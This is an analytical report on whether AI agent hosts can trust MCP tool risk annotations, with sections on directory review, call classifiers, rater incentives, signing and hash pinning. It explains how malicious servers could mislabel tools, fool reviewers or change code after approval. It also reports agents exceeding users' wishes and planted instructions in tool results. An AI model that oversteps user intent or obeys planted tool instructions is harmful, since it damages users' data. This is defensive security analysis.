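The payoffs from the earlier game measure the value of the missing fact. The user loses 5 for each prompt and 100 for each harmful call made without one. The agent calls each tool once, and the user would have refused all six changes because the model picked the wrong notes.

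| Host's policy | User's total loss |
|---|---|
| Never prompt | 600 |
| Prompt on every call | 200 |
| Prompt unless declared read-only, all labels correct | 30 |
| The same, with one of the six wrongly declared read-only | 125 |
| The same, with two of the six wrongly declared read-only | 220 |

Correct hints save the user 170 compared with prompting on every call, even though the host already trusted the server. The hints stop being worth using once two of the six labels are wrong, so the author's competence matters as well as their honesty. If the user would have approved most of the changes anyway, the host could tolerate more wrong labels.

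A host could get the same information elsewhere. It could guess from the tools' names, which works for `delete_note` but not for `sync_notes` or `merge_notes`. A reviewer could label all forty tools, but would have to check them again after each update. The tools' author already has this information in most cases, so using the hint usually takes the least work.

### Defaults for an organisation's own servers

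An organisation that writes and runs its own notes server has the best grounds for accepting that server's hints, because it knows who wrote them, chooses which version to deploy and can correct a wrong label the same day. The Model Context Protocol post of March 2026 suggests that annotations from a company's internal servers can drive policy, while those from a random server on the internet are "informational at best".

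The post describes the internal servers as running behind authentication, but that alone is little reason to trust them. Authentication lets a server identify its callers, but it gives the host no information about what the server's code does. "Internal" can also be misleading, because the company may only be running a copy of an npm package written by a stranger. A company that had hosted `postmark-mcp` on its own machines would still have leaked its email.

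For servers the organisation writes itself, a reasonable default is to skip the dialog when `readOnlyHint` is true and show it otherwise, including when the hint is missing. This default ignores `destructiveHint: false`, so users see more prompts, but Yao and colleagues note that it guards against authors who set that value by mistake. For example, the host would still ask before running an `update_note` tool whose author thinks overwriting a note isn't destructive.

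Because the hint is only a default, an administrator should be able to overrule it. If someone discovers that `search_notes` keeps a history of queries, the administrator can require a dialog for that tool until the author fixes the label. Developers can make such mistakes rarer by changing a function and its hint in the same commit, so that reviewers see both.

Few hosts distinguish between servers in this way, because most treat installation as the trust signal. The Model Context Protocol post calls finer distinctions "more of a design opportunity than a widely shipped feature." But installing a notes server shows only that the user wanted one. It is evidence that the server meets the four conditions only if the user checked them first, and most users can't audit a server's code, or even see it if the server is remote. Many probably rely on where they found the server.

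### What the official registry checks

The official MCP registry is a public catalogue of servers, still in preview. Authors must authenticate before they publish, and the method they choose determines how the server's name begins, according to the Model Context Protocol instructions. A user signed in to GitHub as alice can publish under `io.github.alice/`, while a name that begins with `com.example` requires control of example.com. The registry also checks that an npm package contains the same server name as its entry, according to the Model Context Protocol publishing guide. This makes it harder to attach an entry to somebody else's package.

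These checks establish who published an entry, but not whether the publisher is honest or competent. The registry relies on the wider ecosystem to scan the servers' code, and the Model Context Protocol documentation suggests that downstream catalogues add their own security checks or ratings. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* calls the registry "quite permissive" and says it removes only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. None of those categories covers a working tool with a careless `readOnlyHint: true`.

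An identity check might still have made `postmark-mcp` less convincing, because its developer could not have published it in the registry under Postmark's domain without controlling that domain. But the developer could have used their own GitHub name followed by `postmark-mcp`, and a hurried user might not have noticed the difference.

According to the Model Context Protocol FAQ, the metadata for a published version can't change. But for a remote server, that metadata includes an address, and the author can replace the program at that address without changing the metadata.

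### The notes server in Anthropic's directory

Anthropic and OpenAI each run a directory for their own hosts, and both have rules about hints. Suppose the notes server's author runs it remotely and submits it to Anthropic's Connectors Directory. (A connector is Anthropic's term for a server that a user has connected to Claude.) Anthropic describes ten steps in its developer portal:

1. The author enters the server's HTTPS address.
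2. The portal fetches the tools and uses their hints to sort them into read-only and write tools. It flags both `search_notes` and `delete_note`, because every tool needs a title and the original definitions have none. The author adds the titles on the server.
3. The author writes the public listing, including a description, a privacy policy link and a support contact.
4. They describe the main uses and declare whether the connector reads data, writes data or both.
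5. They enter the company's name, website and contact person.
6. They specify how users sign in.
7. They state whether the underlying API is their own, and whether the connector handles health data or sponsored content.
8. They confirm that they have run every tool themselves.
9. They accept seven policy statements, on subjects such as prompt injection and financial transactions.
10. They check their answers and submit.

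Anthropic then automatically scans the submission for policy compliance and, by default, lists it as a "Community" connector. In step 2, the portal checks that the hints exist. In step 4, the same author who wrote the hints makes a similar declaration and could easily make the two agree.

According to Anthropic, some Community connectors later go through a slower "Verified" review, in which reviewers run a functional test of each tool. A reviewer who called `search_notes` could notice if notes vanished from the test account, but probably wouldn't notice if the server sent copies elsewhere. Anthropic tells users that verification is not a security audit and the developer controls the tools and can change them after review.

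The limits of the automatic scan matter because hints have safety weight in Claude. According to Anthropic's review criteria, hints determine automatic permissions. Read-only tools can run without a confirmation for each call, while destructive tools always prompt for one. A connector's tools run the same way whichever label the connector has, according to the same criteria. So a false `readOnlyHint: true` on a Community connector could let a tool run without that confirmation even though no one at Anthropic had tested it.

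Anthropic advises users to use Community connectors only from developers they trust. This advice is sensible but insufficient when a host treats installation as a sign of trust. The host then relies on the user's judgement, and the user may have chosen the server because it was in the directory.

One of Anthropic's rules makes accurate hints easier to write. Reviewers reject any tool that accepts both safe HTTP methods, such as GET, and unsafe ones, such as DELETE, even if the tool's description explains the difference. The author of a `manage_notes` tool that both reads and deletes would have to split it into separate tools, and could then label each one correctly.

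### Required hints and accurate hints

Anthropic's (2026) software directory policy, dated 15 April, requires all applicable annotations and descriptions that precisely match what a tool does. An Anthropic FAQ about an earlier, form-based submission process attributes 30% of rejections to missing tool annotations. This is the only rejection figure in Anthropic's developer documentation. The FAQ doesn't give the number of submissions or rejections, so the figure doesn't show how often authors failed review. It also covers only missing annotations, not false ones.

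Under MCP's pessimistic defaults, a missing hint only leads to an extra dialog. But a rule against missing hints forces every author to make a claim, including those who would have left the field blank because they weren't sure. If they guess `readOnlyHint: true`, the host may skip a dialog that the default would have kept. The requirement therefore improves safety only if the review also catches enough wrong answers.

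OpenAI looks for incorrect hints. Its *Plugin guidelines* require authors to set `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` explicitly to true or false. (A plugin is OpenAI's package for distributing servers and other additions to ChatGPT and Codex.) Its *Remote MCP server review requirements* list mismatched hints as a common reason for rejection but don't give a percentage.

If the notes server sends `readOnlyHint: false` for `search_notes`, the author can't fix this by describing the tool as "functionally read-only" in the submission form. The author has to correct the hint on the server and have OpenAI scan it again. OpenAI's guidelines also rule out a read-only label for tools that start stateful jobs or workflows. This may explain why the developer who posted *Clarification needed on rejection feedback* had a submission rejected. The developer suspected that the reviewers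 had objected to a tool that creates a session on the company's backend.

Detailed definitions like these can settle some honest disagreements over what counts as "destructive". The guidelines class overwriting and irreversible sends as destructive, and say that being able to undo an action doesn't by itself justify `destructiveHint: false`. So overwriting a note, sending an email and probably moving a note to a bin would all need `destructiveHint: true`.

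Organisations still define the hints differently. The protocol's schema allows `destructiveHint: false` for a tool that sends email. Anthropic's rule calls for `destructiveHint: true` on tools that modify or delete data, and doesn't clearly cover email either. An author who sends the same hints to every host has to choose between the definitions. The safest choice is `true` wherever any definition requires it, though this will produce some extra prompts.

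Review is also likely to catch careless authors more often than malicious ones, because careless authors don't try to hide their mistakes. In the invented catalogue of 1,000 tools, honest authors had mislabelled 39 tools that write data as read-only, and another ten tools were malicious. Suppose a review corrects 80% of the honest mistakes but removes only 20% of the malicious tools.

| "Read-only" tools | Before review | After review |
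|---|---|---|
| Share that write | 7.6% | 2.6% |
| Share that are malicious | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Expected harm per unprompted call | 15.5 | 13.0 |

In the last row, a malicious call again counts as 1,000 times as harmful as an unwanted ordinary write. The review removes about two thirds of the errors but only 16% of the expected harm. It would remove a much larger share of the harm on a company's internal servers, where nearly all the errors are honest.

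### Changes after the listing

A review covers the server as it was when the reviewer looked at it. The two directories have different rules for later changes.

| Change to the notes server | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The author adds `export_notes` | Users get the tool after it passes automated checks | Users get it without a new submission |
| The author relabels `delete_note` as read-only | The old hint stays in use until the new one passes | The new hint needs no new submission |
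| The author relabels `search_notes` as a writing tool | The old hint stays in use until the new one passes | The new hint needs no new submission |
| `search_notes` starts deleting notes, with the same hint | Takes effect at once | Takes effect at once |

OpenAI used to store a plugin's tool definitions as a reviewed snapshot, so any change to them needed another submission, according to a reply in jbrodriguez's *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*. The reply was to a developer who reported that a small change to one tool's description hadn't appeared in ChatGPT. OpenAI now scans each published server daily and publishes changes to the tools that pass, according to its *Upload and submit your plugin*. It holds back the others, and the plugin's author can appeal.

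Holding back changes stops an author from getting a server approved with honest hints and then relabelling `delete_note`. But it can delay a warning. If an honest author adds a query history to `search_notes` and changes its `readOnlyHint` to `false`, the old `true` stays in use until a scan finds the change and the new definition passes. OpenAI could avoid this delay by immediately accepting changes that increase caution and holding only those that reduce it.

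Neither approach helps when the server's code changes but the hint doesn't. OpenAI stores each tool's definition but not the server's implementation, and it acknowledges in its review requirements that server changes take effect before a scan can discover or approve them. If a server adds a deletion step to `search_notes`, the stored definition stays the same, so comparing definitions would not reveal the change.

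Anthropic's rules for remote servers are looser. Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* still lets developers change tools without resubmitting. An older version also said that there was no scheduled re-review and that Claude would pick up new tools on the next connection, but the current page omits both statements. The directory policy provides for "initial and ongoing reviews" but sets no schedule.

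Anthropic also measures how listed servers perform, including their error rates, response times and usage by tool, according to its dashboard guide. These measurements can reveal a broken server but would not reveal a false hint, because a search tool that secretly deletes notes can still return results quickly and without errors.

The difficulty is greatest for remote servers, because the code runs on the author's machines. When a developer updates the files in a Claude plugin, Anthropic scans the new version and keeps offering the last published one if the new one fails the scan. A directory can't do this with a program it doesn't host.

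For software that users run themselves, a registry could go further and check hints against the code. Stacklok (2026) proposes this, and already matches the container images (packaged programs ready to run) in its registry to their source code. In its post, Stacklok calls checking the hints a "natural next step", but in a question-and-answer section on the same page it says it already does this for servers from its registry. Customers should find out which is true before they skip any dialogs, especially since Stacklok sells the platform that would use the hints.

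### The reviewer's account and the user's

A reviewer may also see different tools from the user. According to the Model Context Protocol tools page, the current specification allows a server's tool list to vary with the request's authorisation, but not from one connection to another. The usual reason is harmless: a notes server might offer `delete_note` only to users with permission to delete, so a reviewer with a read-only account would never see that tool or its hints.

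Complete test accounts reduce this problem for honest authors. OpenAI asks for a fully featured demo account with sample data, and Anthropic asks for a fully populated one in its review criteria.

A malicious author supplies the test account, so they know which requests come from the reviewer and could make the server behave perfectly for that account and differently for everyone else. OpenAI also asks developers of plugins with a server to supply five test cases in which the plugin should work and three in which it should not act.

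OpenAI's stored definitions provide some protection. If the server hides `export_notes` from the account used for the scan, the tool has no approved definition, so users presumably won't get it. But the server can also give everyone the same definition of `search_notes` and run a different function when an ordinary customer calls it. The specification's limits on how tool lists may vary don't prevent this, because the list is the same for everyone.

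A directory could make this harder by testing with customer accounts that its staff opened without telling the author. That would be easy for a free notes service but more difficult for one that accepts only companies with a contract.

### Rejection and removal as penalties

A directory can also penalise an author after the review. OpenAI reserves the right to remove any plugin at any time without notice, and developers can appeal. Anthropic requires servers to keep complying with its policy to stay listed.

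Like other penalties, delisting deters an established company more than an anonymous author who can return under another name. OpenAI makes returning harder by verifying the identity of every individual or business that publishes a plugin. This raises the penalty F in the earlier condition for deterrence, d × F > G.

Verification does less to raise the chance of detection, d. OpenAI's daily scans may catch a suspicious definition, and the company reviews reports from users. But users can't report a server that secretly copies their notes until they notice something is wrong.

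## Risk labels written by the host or a third party

A host can also ignore the server author's hints and get its labels from somebody else. The author no longer chooses the label but may still influence it. For example, if a reviewer marks `search_notes` as read-only after reading its description, the label still depends on what the author wrote.

| Who writes the label | What they can examine | Who bears the cost of an error | What happens when the tool changes |
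|---|---|---|---|
| The host's maker | The code of its own built-in tools, but often only the definitions of other people's | Users, and the maker if users leave | A new release can update a built-in tool and its label together |
| An organisation's administrator | The server's documentation and the data that the organisation keeps behind it | The organisation | The label stays until somebody edits it |
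| An independent rater | Whatever its budget and access allow | Mostly users | The label ages until the next test |
| A language model | The definition, the code or the call, depending on what the host sends | Users | A model that judges every call starts afresh each time |

### Labels from host makers and administrators

Host makers know their own tools best. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a fixed list of built-in tools that can't modify anything, such as file reads and text search, and runs them without further checks, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Makers label few outside tools this way. Among the hosts that Yao and colleagues examined, Crush exempts five tools in Docker's gateway from its prompts, and Cherry Studio prompts only for listed tools on a file server it supplies.

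An administrator knows things that neither the maker nor the server's author does, for instance that the notes contain patient records. Both kinds of error also affect the administrator's organisation, since its staff lose time to needless prompts and its data can be harmed when a prompt is missing. Claude Code enforces such labels, according to its documentation on permissions. If an organisation sets a connector's tool to "ask" and the setting reaches the session, Claude Code won't approve that tool automatically in any mode, even the one that bypasses most prompts.

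Administrators can label destinations as well as tools. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains how an organisation can list the code repositories, storage buckets and web domains it trusts. Whether an upload is routine or a leak can depend on where it goes, which a label on the upload tool can't show.

Some labels that appear to come from a third party are still self-declared. StackOne, a company that connects agents to other firms' services, marks each action as read, write, delete, search or execute and derives the MCP hints from that, according to its *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026). StackOne also exposes the tools itself, so the host still receives a self-declaration, even though another company built the underlying service. One mapping covers the whole catalogue, so corrections and mistakes both spread quickly. In StackOne's example, a "write" action gets `destructiveHint: false`,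 which would be wrong for an action that overwrites a note.

### Classifiers that read the author's description

A language model can label thousands of tools with little compute if it reads only their definitions. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 6,108 tools on a five-level risk scale from their names and descriptions. The tools came from two collections used to test agents. All three models chose the same level for 84.4% of tools in one collection but only 45.7% in the other, where descriptions were often more abstract.

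The researchers settled the larger disagreements by hand. A human expert then rated 150 of the tools without seeing the resulting labels. The expert's rating matched the label for 60.0% of these tools and was within one level of it for 77.3%, but the weighted kappa was only 0.36. Most of the largest differences involved tools whose descriptions were vague about access to personal, financial or health data. The expert rated these tools more cautiously.

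Agreement among the three models mostly shows how clear a description is. If `search_notes` secretly deletes notes but its description is "Find notes that contain a phrase", all three will label it safe, and adding a fourth model wouldn't help.

Descriptions can still reveal risks that an honest author overlooked. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads only tools' names, descriptions and input schemas to find tools through which an attacker's text could reach the model. In a test on 177 tools from 20 widely used servers, it found 94 of the 95 that people had confirmed as vulnerable. That figure doesn't count false alarms. The method also assumes that servers are benign and descriptions are truthful, so it can catch careless authors' mistakes but offers little protection against malicious authors.

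A classifier that reads code depends much less on the author's claims. Yao and colleagues' automatic search, which relied on clues such as verbs, annotations and descriptions, missed 83% of the destructive tools in 40 repositories whose tools the researchers listed in full. The language models that read the code mostly agreed with the human labellers, although the labellers checked only tools that the search had flagged. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* applied a model-based checker to 2,214 servers, so this approach isn't limited to small samples.

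### Qwen Code and classifiers that judge calls

The host can also classify each call when the agent requests it. The agent's model writes the arguments, so they give the host evidence that the server's author doesn't directly control.

Qwen Code, a coding agent, uses such a classifier by default. According to Qwen Code's *Auto Mode*, the agent approves built-in reading tools and edits inside the project folder without using the classifier. For most other calls, a language model first decides in about 300 milliseconds whether to block the call. If it decides to block, a slower second stage reasons about the call and can overturn that decision.

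For MCP tools, however, the classifier normally receives only the tool's name, which the tool's author chose. Qwen Code forwards the arguments only if the author has opted in, to keep passwords and long texts out of the classifier. The classifier therefore has less information about a call to `delete_note` than a user who sees an ordinary dialog. Qwen Code compensates by blocking most of these calls. After three blocks in a row, it asks the user about the next call.

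A user can avoid the blocks by writing a rule that allows a particular tool, and calls to that tool then bypass the classifier. Anyone who often searches their notes will probably write one for `search_notes`. The rule makes the user the labeller, and it still applies if the code behind the tool's name changes.

Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, including their arguments. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because they may contain an attacker's instructions. The classifier shouldn't rely on claims from the party it is judging, which is also the reason to ignore a server's hints.

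In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a set of 10,000 real calls by employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as having the user's consent.

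A classifier's judgment may still be better than a tired user's. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session where one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which supports the concern that needless prompts make users careless. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the product.

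The wording of a classifier's rules matters a great deal as well. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested models that return a probability for each rule instead of writing text. The test set contained 2,643 invented tool calls and 28 rules on matters such as permanent deletion. Beno then replaced one-sentence rules with rules that also gave examples and counterexamples. For one model, Jev 1.14, the results on held-out calls were:

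| Rule text | Hazards detected | Harmless actions interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence definition | 89.3% | 30.6% |
| Definition with examples and counterexamples | 98.2% | 4.8% |

Even a small error rate per rule adds up when the host checks 23 rules on each action, which is why the short definitions caused so many interruptions. The improvement also suggests that models, like tool authors, need a precise definition of "destructive". Beno, who works for a company that sells this kind of checking, does not claim that the classifiers withstand attackers. On 20 actions longer than 16 KiB, ten models that had caught every hazard caught only 65.2% when they were given just the beginning of the input.

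All these call classifiers work better on shell commands than on calls to somebody else's server, because a command's text usually shows what it will do, while a server call shows only what the agent asked for. A classifier that read every argument to `postmark-mcp` would have seen only an ordinary email, as would a user reading the dialog. Classifiers can catch a model that picks the wrong note or follows planted instructions, but they can't detect what the server does after it receives a harmless-looking request.

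### Privacy seals that marked worse websites

Independent raters could test the server itself, but they need a reason to do it well. In the 2000s, websites could buy privacy seals from certifiers such as TRUSTe and display them to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared the certifiers' member lists with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each web form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs it found on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

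The comparison covered about half a million of the most visited sites:

| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among them | Untrustworthy share of sites without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

A site with TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as one without it. By Bayes' rule, a seal is good news only if

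P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

For TRUSTe, the left side was 0.17% and the right side 0.38%. The seal remained a bad sign after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type. It was also a bad sign among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

Economists call this adverse selection, in which the people most eager to accept an offer are the ones who make it a bad deal for others. The game with 100 servers shows how this could happen with tools. A skipped prompt is worth 10 to a safe author and 100 to a malicious one. If a rater sells a "safe" label for 20 without checking anything, and hosts skip the prompt for labelled tools, all ten malicious authors buy it and none of the 90 safe authors do. A fee of 8 would attract the safe authors too, but malicious authors would keep applying unless the rater rejected more than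 92% of them.

TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and charged up to $7,999 a year. It had revoked only two certifications in ten years. None of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require any change from a member. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman points out that tough rules are unlikely when certifiers earn money only if they issue a certificate.

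TRUSTe's membership also became less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years, so the comparison shows that less trustworthy sites joined but doesn't show how any site behaved at the time. The seal may have survived because users were slow to learn and still associated it with its reputable early members.

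TRUSTe disputed the study's methods, saying that its own ratings erred towards trusting companies, whereas SiteAdvisor's sometimes erred the other way. That is a fair criticism of the absolute numbers, but strictness alone doesn't explain why certified sites did worse, because a strict tester would find more bad sites in both groups. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things like spyware that TRUSTe's rules didn't cover. The study therefore shows that the seal was a poor guide to what users cared about, not that members broke TRUSTe's rules. Edelman disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

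The evidence in favour of BBBOnLine is weaker than the evidence against TRUSTe. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in more detail, but its better result is based on three bad sites and wasn't statistically significant. Among sites with downloads or forms, the estimated effect of its seal was negative, but also not significant.

### What a tool rater would need to do differently

A rater could avoid this kind of adverse selection by rating every server it can reach, whether or not the author applies, as SiteAdvisor did with websites. A rater that doesn't depend on authors' fees also has less reason to be lenient.

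Hosts could pay for the ratings instead, but a host that advertises uninterrupted work may prefer a lenient rater. A rater that gets blamed only for missed attacks has an incentive to overstate risk. If it labels all 100 tools dangerous, it never misses a dangerous one, but the user again gets a prompt on every call, with a loss of 500. Buyers therefore need to know how often a rater labels safe tools dangerous and how often it labels dangerous tools safe.

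Edelman suggests holding certifiers liable for negligent mistakes and making them publish complaints. Liability would make the rater bear some of the losses that now fall on users. Publishing complaints about a tool's label would be easier to arrange, but would reveal only the harms that users notice.

### When a second signal adds information

The Model Context Protocol maintainers claim that a policy engine can use imperfect hints if it checks them against other signals. A small example can test this claim.

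Suppose 10 of 100 tools are dangerous and all 90 safe tools carry an accurate `readOnlyHint: true`. The host can add one of two checkers. The first reads the tool's description and always agrees with the hint, because the same author wrote both. The second reads the code. It clears 90% of the safe tools and mistakenly clears 20% of the dangerous ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the author's. The table shows the share of passing tools that are dangerous.

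| Signals that must say "safe" | All ten dangerous tools have malicious authors, who lie | All ten have honest authors, three of whom mislabel their tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | 10% | 3.2% |
| Hint and description checker | 10% | 3.2% |
| Code checker | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Hint and code checker | 2.4% | 0.7% |

The description checker changes nothing in either column. In general, once the hint says "safe", a second "safe" multiplies the odds of danger by

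P(second says safe | dangerous, hint says safe) / P(second says safe | safe, hint says safe)

If the second signal copies the first, both probabilities are 1, so the odds stay the same. For the code checker, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22.

The engine does well against malicious authors, but the hint contributes nothing there, because the code checker alone gives the same 2.4%. The hint helps only in the honest column, where it reduces the dangerous share from 2.4% to 0.7%. The maintainers' claim is therefore right about careless authors, but for malicious ones it means only that an engine can tolerate a bad signal if it also has a good one.

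Real signals are rarely as independent as the code checker in this example. A confusing library might mislead both the author and the checker, and a malicious author can make code hard to read. Some signals that seem to come from the host also depend on labels. For example, a host can tell whether a session has accessed private data only if somebody has labelled the tools that return it.

A second check can also correct exaggerated warnings. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) reports that an analysis of 12,230 tools marked 5,666 as potentially risky. Tests of those tools confirmed a risky capability in 1,062, fewer than one in five. A host that prompted users whenever the first analysis marked a tool would have interrupted them far more often than one that relied on the test results.

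### Tens of thousands of servers and few raters

Afsar counted 24,135 servers in the official registry on 22 August 2026, which had grown by about 195 servers a day since mid-July. The servers that Afsar managed to start had about 14 tools each on average. If new servers have as many, roughly 2,800 new tools are added each day. At ten minutes per tool, reviewing them all would take about 58 people working eight-hour days. Many published servers never start, which would reduce the work, but updates would add to it.

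Zhang and colleagues' program cost an average of $1.65 per server, so it could analyse the whole registry for about $40,000. It costs this little because it reads only what server authors wrote. Some servers provide little else to read. Of the 18,770 registry servers Zhang and colleagues counted, 3,007 (16.0%) were available remotely and listed neither a package nor a source repository.

BBBOnLine faced the same choice between coverage and scrutiny. It checked applicants for its privacy seal carefully, had a backlog of them, and had approved only 631 sites before the programme closed to new ones. Its separate reliability seal had lighter checks and about 50,000 members, which Edelman found somewhat less trustworthy.

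Labels also go out of date. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, reports that half of those with several versions had changed what they advertised, two in five silently. Another 370 servers had kept their name but moved to a different host address. A host can reduce this problem by tying each outside label to an exact package version and tool definition. If either changes, the host returns to the pessimistic default. For a remote server, the host can check only the definition.

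Because there are so few raters, the author's own hints are still useful as a first draft. In the invented catalogue of 1,000 tools, authors declared 649 read-only. To find where the host can safely skip the dialog, a rater needs to check only those, because the host will show it for the other 351 anyway. The host can act on an author's warnings immediately, but wait for the rater before it skips the dialog because of a read-only hint.

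A rater can also use the draft to decide where to look first. If an author calls `search_notes` read-only and a code checker finds a database write, one of them is wrong, and a person should find out which. An honest author may know about something the rater can't see, such as a query log on a remote machine. But a malicious author's draft will match the tool's description, so the rater also needs to check some tools where no discrepancy appears.

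## Signatures prove who made a claim, not that it is true

A label is useful only if it belongs to the tool that the host is about to call. When a host receives `readOnlyHint: true` for `search_notes`, it may need to check that the notes server's author wrote that value and that the tool hasn't changed since someone reviewed it. MCP checks neither, so several developers have proposed that authors sign their tool definitions.

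### How an author signs `search_notes`

A digital signature needs two related keys. The author keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not create one. Assay's *Tool Signing Specification v1* (2026), a draft scheme for MCP tools, works roughly like this:

1. The author generates the two keys.
2. The author's software rewrites the definition in a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order and no spaces between them.
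3. The software signs this text with the private key and adds the signature to the definition.
4. The server sends the signed definition in its reply to `tools/list`.
5. The host removes the signature, rewrites the rest in the same standard form and checks the signature with the public key.
6. The host checks that the key is on its owner's list of trusted keys.

For `search_notes`, step 2 produces this text:

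```json
{"annotations":{"openWorldHint":false,"readOnlyHint":true},"description":"Find notes that contain a phrase","inputSchema":{"properties":{"phrase":{"type":"string"}},"required":["phrase"],"type":"object"},"name":"search_notes"}
```

If anyone changes a single character, step 5 fails. Programs also have to agree on every byte. Before signing, Assay adds a short text that marks the data as an MCP tool, and that text's length. The draft gives the length as 35 bytes in one passage and 38 in another. The correct length is 35, and a programmer who used 38 would create signatures that other programs reject.

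Step 6 matters because anyone can generate keys. Assay lets authors put their public key in the definition, but hosts must not base trust on that key alone, because an attacker who replaced the definition could also replace the key.

If all six steps succeed, the host has verified that somebody with access to a trusted private key signed this exact definition, including `readOnlyHint: true`. The hint may still be false, and the author may no longer stand by it. Assay records the time of signing, but the signature doesn't cover that time. If the author discovers that `search_notes` stores every query, changes the hint to `false` and signs the new definition, the old signature remains valid. An attacker who can alter the server's replies could then keep sending the old definition.

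### Four separate claims

People sometimes call a tool "verified" when they have checked only one of these claims:

| Claim | What supports it | How `readOnlyHint: true` could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| This key signed the definition | A digital signature | The key's owner lied or made a mistake |
| The definition has not changed since approval | Hash pinning | The hint was already false, or only the code changed |
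| This build came from this source | Build provenance | The source contains a write |
| The code behaves as described | Code review, tests or a proof | The reviewer or the tests missed the write |

### Pinning an approved definition

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. With a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find two definitions with the same fingerprint. When a user approves `search_notes`, the host can store the definition's fingerprint and compare it with a new one each time it fetches the tool list. This is called pinning, and it needs no keys and no help from the server's author. The database company DataStax keeps such fingerprints in a file next to its code, and any change to a definition fails its automated checks until a developer has looked at it.

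A pin protects only the fields included in the fingerprint. According to its PyPI page, mcpseal hashes each tool's name, description and input schema. If that is all it hashes, an author could set `readOnlyHint: true` on `delete_note` after the user had approved it, without changing the fingerprint.

jkelly-dev1, in *hardened-mcp-server*, tested 20 ways of computing the fingerprint against eight harmful changes, including a switched `readOnlyHint`. The methods differed in which fields they covered and in how they tidied the text first.

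| What the fingerprint covers | Harmful changes detected, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Name | 0 |
| Name and description | 1 or 2 |
| Every field that MCP defines for a tool | 5 or 6 |
| The whole definition as received | 6 or 7 |

All 20 methods missed one change, in which the tool's input schema pointed to a document on another site and somebody edited that document without touching the definition. This is a personal project with invented changes, so the counts don't measure how often real attacks would succeed. Still, they show that a host should fingerprint the whole definition, because most approval dialogs never show users the fields that the narrower methods leave out.

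A pin also works only when the host rechecks the definition, and the server influences how often that happens by setting the list's cache lifetime. In jkelly-dev1's simulation, a server changed a tool after approval and set a lifetime of five minutes, while the host made a decision about the tool every 30 seconds. A host that respected the lifetime made nine decisions before it detected the change, while a host that refetched the list at least once a minute made one.

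MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design record for a product that monitors MCP traffic, describes a proposal for servers to publish a fingerprint of every tool. The published fingerprint alone would be another self-declaration, because a malicious server could change a tool's definition and keep publishing the approved fingerprint. The host therefore has to calculate the fingerprint itself.

The host should also store each pin under the server's address or launch command from the host's own settings. If it uses the server's self-reported name instead, an impostor can copy the name and the definition and inherit the user's approval, as jkelly-dev1 demonstrated with two servers.

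None of this helps if the first definition was false. Some hosts pin the first definition they receive. MCP Hangar rejects that as a security risk and requires an administrator to approve each new fingerprint, but an administrator who believes a false `readOnlyHint: true` will still pin it.

### Sigstore and transparency logs

Long-lived private keys are a burden, because authors lose them and attackers steal them. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets an author sign with an ordinary online account instead:

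1. The author logs in, for example with GitHub.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links a new key to that account for about ten minutes.
3. The author's software signs the package or definition and discards the private key.
4. A public log records the signature and the certificate.

The log is append-only. Each new entry changes a summary hash of the whole log, so the operator can't delete or rewrite an old entry without detection as long as outsiders keep copies of earlier hashes. A host can check that the signature entered the log while the certificate was valid. The log entry also provides a trustworthy signing time, which Assay's local signatures lack.

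For the notes server, the result is a statement such as "the GitHub account alice signed this definition on 3 September". Sigstore does not check whether the tool is read-only. If a thief uses Alice's account to sign a false definition, the signature will look valid to every host. It will also appear in the log, where Alice can discover the theft, but few hobbyists are likely to watch the log.

Signing MCP tools this way is still mostly a plan. According to Assay's *ADR-011* (2026), Assay had delivered signing with local keys by February 2026, but Sigstore support was still pending and reserved for its enterprise version.

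### Provenance from source to build

A user who installs the notes server usually gets a built package rather than its source code. A reviewer may read the source and find that `search_notes` never writes, but that finding helps the user only if the package was built from the same source.

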